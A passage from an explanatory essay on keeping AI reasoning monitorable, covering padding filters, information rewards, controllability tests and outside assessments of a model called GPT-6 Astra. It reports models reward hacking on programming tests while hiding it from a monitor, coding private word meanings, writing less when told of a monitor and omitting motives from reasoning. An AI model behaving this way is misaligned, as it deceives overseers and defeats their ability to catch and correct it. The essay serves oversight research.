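A more basic problem with training thoughts and actions on separate signals is that an agent could learn to write what the corrector would have written while choosing its action some other way. Better play and sensible transcripts don't rule this out, so the result still needs an editing test. A corrector might also rewrite any thought that admitted to cheating, which would teach the agent to leave the admission out.

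### Filtering out padding

Parekh and Goyal address the narrower problem of reasoning that continues after the answer is settled. Their method, ProFIL, takes reasoning from a base model and finds the commitment point, where the model first gives the correct answer if forced to answer. It labels every later step as padding. It then uses these labels to train a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, and freezes both the probe and a copy of the base model.

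During reinforcement learning, the frozen copy processes each new rollout and the probe estimates how likely each step is to be padding. If the average across steps reaches a threshold, usually 0.5, the rollout's reward and advantage are set to zero. Suppose three of four rollouts are correct and one of those three is padded. The rewards change from 1, 1, 1, 0 to 1, 1, 0, 0. The two concise correct rollouts get an advantage of +1, the wrong one gets −1, and the padded one gets 0. Training then makes the concise correct rollouts more likely, but doesn't directly make the padded one less likely.

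The filter also creates a learning signal where there was none. If all four rollouts are correct and one is padded, ordinary GRPO learns nothing from them because their rewards are equal. With the filter, the rewards become 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the difference is due only to the reasoning. The filter therefore puts direct pressure on the reasoning, even though the reward can never exceed that for a correct answer.

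The clearest improvement was on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, where the share of responses that the probe flagged fell from 26.7% to 7.6%. The reasoning became only 4% shorter. A length penalty shortened it more but raised the share of flagged responses to 37.4%, so shortening alone did not remove the padding. On school mathematics, the share fell from 0.6% to zero, a difference of only about three responses out of 500.

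Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 77.8% to 83.0%. On LiveCodeBench, the best score during training rose from 30% to 37%, but the final model solved 18.3% of the problems when it always chose the most likely token, compared with 21.4% without the filter. That difference is four problems out of 131, and each condition had only one run, so it may be chance. The filter may also have made the model worse, because the labels treat a final check that finds no error as padding. For each rollout, the extra scoring took about 60% as long as the usual update, not counting generation time.

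### Rewarding informative reasoning

The detector for template collapse measures how much the reasoning reveals about the prompt. A related reward measures how much the reasoning reveals about the model's own output once the prompt is known. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, estimate it by scoring each output after every reasoning text from the same group:

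$$r_i=\frac{1}{\ell_i}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1}+p_{i2}+\dots+p_{in})/n}.$$

Here $p_{ik}$ is the probability the model assigns to rollout $i$'s output given the prompt and rollout $k$'s reasoning, $\ell_i$ is the output's length in tokens, and $n$ is the number of rollouts.

Suppose the refund agent outputs a single token, and argues for a refund in one rollout and for a refusal in another. If it pays with probability 0.9 after the first text and 0.1 after the second, the reward for paying after the first text is $\log(0.9/0.5)$, or about 0.59. If it pays with probability 0.9 after either text, the reward is zero, as it should be for an agent that responds only to capital letters.

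An agent that correctly argues for a refund every time also gets zero, because its reasoning texts all predict the same decision. The reward can therefore encourage a model to decide the same case differently across attempts, as long as each decision can be predicted from its reasoning. This is less of a problem when the model writes programs, since even two correct programs usually differ in wording. A reward for correctness would also discourage inconsistent decisions.

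The researchers tested the information reward on tasks with deliberate loopholes. In one, any negative number counted as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. A model trained on this task learned to write plausible working and then give a negative number, even when no monitor contributed to the reward. Adding a monitor's verdict to the reward made the concealment worse. When the information reward was added as well, the model never learned to exploit the loophole. In a programming task, the model stopped hacking during training, and in a task about translating mathematics into formal language, it still hacked but less often.

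A later paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), turns the method into a separate stage after ordinary training. It focuses on the least informative reasoning by capping the rewards in each group at the 75th percentile, so texts above that level gain nothing from being more informative. It also limits how far the model's output for a given prompt and reasoning text can change, as measured by the χ² divergence. Without this limit, the model could assign private meanings to words. To use "gate soft" to mean a refund, the refund agent would have to respond to those words differently from the starting model, and it would be penalized for doing so.

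They began with a model that had learned to hack programming tests and hide it from a monitor. A hack here is a program that passes the visible tests but fails a hidden one. The new training stage used no labels, no test results and no verdicts from the monitor.

| | Starting model | Information reward only | Information reward with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 86.3% | 10.7% | 26.6% |
| Correct programs | 11.2% | 20.7% | 48.6% |
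| Hacks the monitor caught | 1.4% | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| Other programs it flagged | 2.9% | 20.1% | 3.9% |

Based on these averages, undetected hacks fell from about 85% of all programs to 17% with the limit. Most of that drop came from the model hacking less, since the monitor still missed more than six in ten of the remaining hacks. But programs that failed even the visible tests, and so were neither hacks nor correct, rose from about 3% to 25%. Without the limit, they rose to 69%.

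The same stage partly repaired reasoning that a length penalty had compressed. On difficult science questions, compression lowered GPT-OSS-120B's monitorability from 3.79 to 3.48 on a 4-point scale that combined legibility and coverage. The stage recovered 56% of this loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the reduction.

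The method changes behaviour as well as reasoning, sometimes in unintended ways. In the earlier paper by Anwar and colleagues, a customer-service model that had learned to deny product defects completely stopped denying them. The monitor's accuracy rose from 73% to 100%, but with no deception left, a monitor that always answered "honest" would also have scored 100%. In another test, the share of responses in which a model mentioned that it was being evaluated fell from 12% to 7% with a weak limit on output changes, but rose to 28% with a strong one. The researchers leave open whether the increase revealed thoughts the model already had or reflected a broader change in behaviour.

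The extra computation comes mainly from scoring. With 16 rollouts, the model has to score 256 pairs of reasoning and output instead of 16. The reasoning also tends to get longer.

### Whether the reward teaches appearance

With any of these rewards, a model may learn to produce reasoning that looks right without becoming easier to oversee. Something like this happened with the consistency reward that encouraged a model to copy captions. Rewarding the reasoning also gives up the advantage OpenAI sees in leaving it as a private space that isn't penalized during training.

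Parekh and Goyal reply with two checks that don't use their probe. In the first, GPT-4.1 judged 100 LiveCodeBench responses from each model without seeing the probe's scores, and rated 73% as faithful with ProFIL and 49% without it. In the second, another judge compared pairs of responses and found the one from the model without ProFIL more padded in 71% of pairs on school mathematics, but only 57% on LiveCodeBench. They also tested the frozen probe against new labels, made by forcing answers, and it still separated padded from unpadded responses perfectly.

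The judges' verdicts are better evidence than the probe's perfect score, because the later cases may have been easier than the original LiveCodeBench test, on which the probe scored 0.928 out of 1. None of these checks shows that the remaining reasoning caused the answer, which Parekh and Goyal acknowledge is a different question.

Anwar and colleagues reply that their method uses no feedback from a monitor, so it doesn't give the model a particular monitor to evade. Pleasant but irrelevant text also earns no reward, because the reasoning has to predict the output. After allowing for length, they found no meaningful increase in the model's ability to control its reasoning on science questions. They accept that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't manipulate its reasoning.

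Their earlier paper proves that reasoning can help a monitor only if it carries information about the output, but that this isn't enough. For example, a model could earn the reward by copying its output into its reasoning, which would add nothing for a monitor that can already read the output. Anwar and colleagues did not observe such copying and suggest it is unlikely because the output isn't fully determined while the model is still reasoning. That argument is weak, since a model can draft its output in the reasoning and then copy it.

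Leaving the reasoning unscored doesn't fully protect it either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies another cause of damage besides the spillover described earlier. Safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking output more likely, so rewarding the output also reinforces that style of reasoning. The paper proposes two countermeasures that gave a better combination of monitorability and performance than ordinary training. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* offers a framework for predicting which rewards will make reasoning harder to monitor.

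It therefore makes sense to try prompt selection before adding any reward on the reasoning. If a developer needs such a reward, the final check should measure something the reward didn't. For instance, after training with the information reward, people could read the reasoning and judge whether it explains the output or just repeats it.

The table includes remedies from earlier sections.

| Failure | Remedy with some evidence | Main limitation |
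|---|---|---|
| Echo Trap or collapse in performance | Training on prompts with varied rewards; asymmetric clipping; removing the KL penalty | Tests used small games, and removing the penalty may allow language drift |
| Loops within a response | Repetition penalty | The model may reword the same idea |
| Template collapse | Keeping the prompts with most of the reward variance; corrected reasoning | Filtering fails when variance is uniform or due to luck; correction needs a capable second model |
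| Steps lost to a length penalty | Information reward after training | Partial recovery and longer reasoning |
| Padding after the answer is settled | ProFIL | May discourage useful checks |
| Mixed languages | Language-consistency reward | Doesn't detect words with private meanings |
| Other language drift | KL penalty with a fixed reference | The evidence comes from earlier language experiments, not long reasoning runs |
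| Action doesn't depend on the reasoning | Rewards based on truncated or scrambled reasoning | Mixed results, including no clear benefit in *Why2Speak* |
| Reasoning contradicts the action | Consistency reward; ranking correct rollouts by their reasoning | The model may copy text or rationalise |
| Reasoning conceals a hack | Information reward during or after training | The monitor still missed most of the remaining hacks in one test |

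## Judging a finished model without access to its training

Most people who rely on a model's reasoning had no part in training it. Suppose a shop buys the refund agent from a supplier. The shop gets the finished version without any earlier checkpoints, and may see only a summary of what the agent writes before each decision. The shop can learn a lot about how the agent decides, but less about whether the written reasoning explains the decisions.

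### What an outsider can test

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run most of the tests described so far, including those that edit the reasoning. The main limitation is the lack of a baseline. If the model ignores its reasoning, an outside tester can't tell whether reinforcement learning caused this unless the developer also released the version from before that training.

A shop using a hosted model can run fewer tests, but it still controls the prompt, so it can run the planted-hint test with capital letters. Comparing the model's decisions with and without the capitals doesn't require any reasoning text. If the capitals change the decisions, explanations that never mention the capitals are incomplete.

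Some providers show a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the raw text. The summariser can turn garbled text into clear prose, delete repetition or drop a relevant sentence, so a detail missing from the summary may still have appeared in the raw reasoning. A legibility score for the summary therefore measures the summariser's writing rather than the model's. If the provider reports how many reasoning tokens the model used, an evaluator can at least check whether the model wrote any reasoning.

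Asking a model for fuller reasoning may not help. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes results from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra revealed less about its reward hacking when OpenAI asked it to be less monitorable, but seemed unable to reveal more when asked.

Outsiders who do have the raw text can use OpenAI's own tests. Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets and the code for the main score with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026). The score is the share of bad cases a monitor catches multiplied by the share of good cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

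Developers have begun to publish two other measures that need less access to the text. One is how well a model performs when it can't write out its reasoning. The other is controllability, which is how well the model can shape its reasoning when told to.

### Performance without written reasoning

Testing a model without written reasoning shows how much its actions could differ from what it writes, but not whether they do. A model that has to write to solve a problem must put some of the work where people can read it, while one that can solve the problem unaided could write one thing and do another. The refund agent can compare 12 with 30 in a single step but may still follow whatever it writes, and only the editing tests can check whether it does.

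Researchers often express this ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes 50% of the time. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes an outside test on 37 benchmarks. On 31 of them, the model had to answer with a single token, so it could not write out any reasoning. The table shows some of the accuracy scores.

| Task, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
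|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| Predicting software test results | 54% | 98% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Arithmetic | 100% | 100% |

Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and scored 19.5 points higher on average. The improvement is clear, but the time horizon is uncertain because Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks and there were too few long tasks to show where it starts to fail. The first estimate was 150 minutes. When the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all, the estimate fell to 19 minutes. When they instead removed the benchmarks it had mastered, the estimate was 9 minutes. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

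One commenter objected that Astra might well solve some two-hour tasks, in which case the imaginary failures make the estimate too low. The objection is reasonable, and no single number seems adequate. Across the 16 benchmarks with usable estimates, the horizon ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle, to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in a record of an agent's actions. A shop would learn more by measuring how many refund claims the agent decides correctly without reasoning.

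A model with a 20-minute horizon could still do more than 20 minutes of unwritten thinking on a long task, by doing many short pieces one after another.

The same researchers found that meaningless text can improve a model's performance. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 points, though the gain was small or absent on most other tasks and performance on one got worse. Lanham and colleagues had found no such benefit from filler in 2023. The new result means that some models can use extra tokens for computation regardless of their content, so a tester who replaces reasoning with filler can no longer assume that the filler contributes nothing.

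### Controllability

If a model can keep a topic out of its reasoning and still act on it, the topic's absence from the text is weak evidence that it didn't influence what the model did. This is why it is useful to measure controllability, the model's ability to follow instructions about its reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced a controllability test, CoT-Control. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain relevant keywords, use only lowercase letters or add a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of reasoning texts that comply.

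OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models, and the frontier models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. The models usually understood the instruction, and many wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking it but continued anyway. Telling the models they were being monitored raised their scores slightly. An automated search for better prompts raised scores on the instructions used in the search, but much of the gain disappeared on new kinds of instruction.

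In two families of open models, larger models had somewhat more control, though the effect levelled off. Control fell when models reasoned for longer. It also fell during reinforcement learning, where the score of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on mathematics dropped by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI found the results reassuring for now and promised to report controllability for future frontier models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

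Later results were less reassuring. Among reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Comparing texts of similar length is fair because longer texts are harder to control. But *Astra is hard to monitor* points out that Astra also tends to write less, so the difference in ordinary use is probably larger.

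Controllability is still an indirect measure. Writing in lowercase is a different skill from concealing a motive, and a model that can conceal something may never do so. A low score doesn't prove honesty. The agent that responds to capital letters doesn't mention them in its reasoning, though nobody told it to leave them out, yet it might fail every task in CoT-Control.

Controllability also hasn't risen steadily with each generation. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all the models current in October 2026, including newer ones. Nobody noticed this when Google released the model because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

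### The AI Security Institute's findings

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release, so it has more access than a customer. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* and warned that the foundations of AI oversight would probably erode without intervention. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected.

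The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that, without written working, Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to.

The first figure deserves some caution. When Astra was released, AISI estimated about 30 minutes and warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training and that testing time had been short. But the outside test on 37 benchmarks also found an increase, so contamination probably doesn't explain the whole increase. The second finding applies only to models given explicit instructions, and AISI gave no figures for how often models omit things in ordinary use.

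Models also seem to take account of their readers. In one AISI test, Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less when told about a monitor. Shorter reasoning gives an outsider less to check, even if it is all true.

Not every result got worse. Models still struggled to keep specified content out of reasoning that ran to tens of thousands of words. In OpenAI's tests without pressure to evade a monitor, Astra's monitorability fell on average but stayed almost perfect or close to Sol's on some tasks. Among Claude models, Mythos Preview had more control over its reasoning than the later Mythos 5.1 under one of the two prompts tested. AISI thinks monitoring is still useful, especially for misbehaviour that requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

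### Better base models and reinforcement learning

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) links only one of the two changes to reinforcement learning. Better base models and some changes in architecture improve performance without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability.

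The study measures the quality of a base model by its perplexity, which is how badly the model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\right).$$

A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity could plausibly improve unwritten reasoning because much human text states a result without the working, so predicting the result well means doing some of the working internally. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity are better at unwritten reasoning. This correlation can't show that perplexity is the cause, since developers tend to improve several things at once. But if lower perplexity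 does improve unwritten reasoning, a developer could remove every fault from its reinforcement learning and still produce models that rely less on their written reasoning.

The architectural concern is recurrent depth, in which a model passes its internal activity through the same layers several times before it writes a token, allowing more computation per token. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, Kahn (2026) describes the worry that Astra's reported use of the technique is a step towards opaque reasoning. Kahn also reports the assurance from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that the company is committed to keeping the reasoning interpretable. OpenAI attributes the decline in Astra's monitorability to greater intelligence and says that the architecture had little effect.

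*Astra is hard to monitor* disputes that. It expected general progress to bring Astra's unwritten horizon to between 5 and 9 minutes, far short of AISI's 30. Earlier work by the *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* team had also predicted that horizons might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade. These forecasts show that the jump was a surprise, but they can't identify its cause. A forecast based on older models would also fail if OpenAI had trained a much better base model than expected.

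The commentary also notes that OpenAI's findings on controllability seem to conflict. Reinforcement learning lowered it in the March result but can raise it according to the November study. The March result came from one small model trained only on mathematics, and such a model may lose its ability to follow unrelated instructions. Frontier models are trained on many kinds of task, some of which reward following instructions closely. This difference in training would explain the conflict, but that is a guess. Given the conflicting results, an outsider can't infer a model's controllability from knowing that it had a lot of reinforcement learning.

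A change in either measure may also have little effect on monitorability. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier OpenAI paper, found that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability at the scale used at the time. It measured monitorability with the score that multiplies the two success rates, using GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor. OpenAI calls the two newer measures imperfect proxies but still concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

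### Whether hard tasks still leave evidence

If a task is too hard for a model to do internally, the model has to write something down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* treats this as a main reason to trust reasoning text, and OpenAI relies on a version of the argument for Astra. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports no evidence that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, and suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In one experiment, Astra had to solve a secret mathematics problem alongside its main task, and a monitor that could read its reasoning and actions detected this every time.

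*Astra is hard to monitor* replies that a task can require a model to write out its reasoning without requiring it to write anything incriminating. For example, a person planning a revolution can still benefit from a notebook that the secret police will read, provided they write down only train times and food prices.

The reply is right about motives. Suppose the refund agent is investigating a complicated fraud involving 40 deliveries and several addresses, and it favours customers who write in capitals. It needs to write down the deliveries to keep track of them, but not the preference, which takes no working to apply. The planted hints in the study by Macar and colleagues worked in much the same way.

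OpenAI's experiment tested whether a model could hide a calculation from a monitor that was looking for irrelevant mathematics. The result is good evidence that Astra can't conceal long chains of working. On a hard task, an outsider can therefore trust the text somewhat as a record of the steps, but much less as a record of why the model preferred one outcome.

### Whether to accept lower performance

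O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that progress in capability must not reduce our ability to scrutinise AI. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) more mildly recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect the reasoning text. *Monitoring Monitorability* suggests one way to preserve our ability to scrutinise models. A developer can often replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, and get similar performance with better monitorability, although this takes more computation.

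One argument against making large sacrifices to preserve reasoning text is that the text may guarantee little. In Astra's system card, OpenAI describes the model's alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. It is also looking into alternatives, such as monitors that read a model's internal activity. If reasoning text will lose its value anyway, accepting a weaker model to preserve it only delays the loss. Sullivan and Koller suggest that nobody can improve monitorability at the frontier without harming performance, although their theorem allows the harm to be tiny.

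OpenAI says it remains committed to monitorability. But according to The Stack, a technology news site, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and OpenAI announced Astra's release about a day later.

Some evidence suggests the downsides could be modest. Anwar and colleagues found that their extra training stage also helped models with undamaged reasoning, making unsafe responses easier to predict and outputs more consistent with the reasoning. But they didn't test it on a model like Astra, and nobody outside the leading companies can measure the downsides there.

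The amount of performance worth giving up for readable reasoning should also depend on how else people can check the result. When a computer can verify a model's mathematical proof, readable reasoning adds little assurance. A shop has no such check on refund decisions, so readable reasoning is more useful there, and a smaller model that reasons at length may decide refunds just as well.

### What developers should disclose

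Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report on monitorability, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. Such reports let outsiders reach their own conclusions. Redwood Research could assess OpenAI's accidental exposure of reasoning to the reward only because OpenAI had published what share of rollouts was affected and what its investigation found. Developers should also state the limits of their tests. Six days after releasing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings.

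An outsider who has to decide how far to trust a model's reasoning would need the developer to disclose:

- whether any part of the reward had access to the reasoning, for what share of rollouts and in which environments, and whether the training data included reasoning from models with such exposure;
- legibility scores for the same prompts at several checkpoints, including the starting model, along with the judge's instructions;
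- how often the reasoning supported the action, with empty reasoning counted separately, and how often editing the reasoning changed the action;
- whether the text that users see is the raw reasoning or a summary, and if it is a summary, how often it omits or adds a reason.
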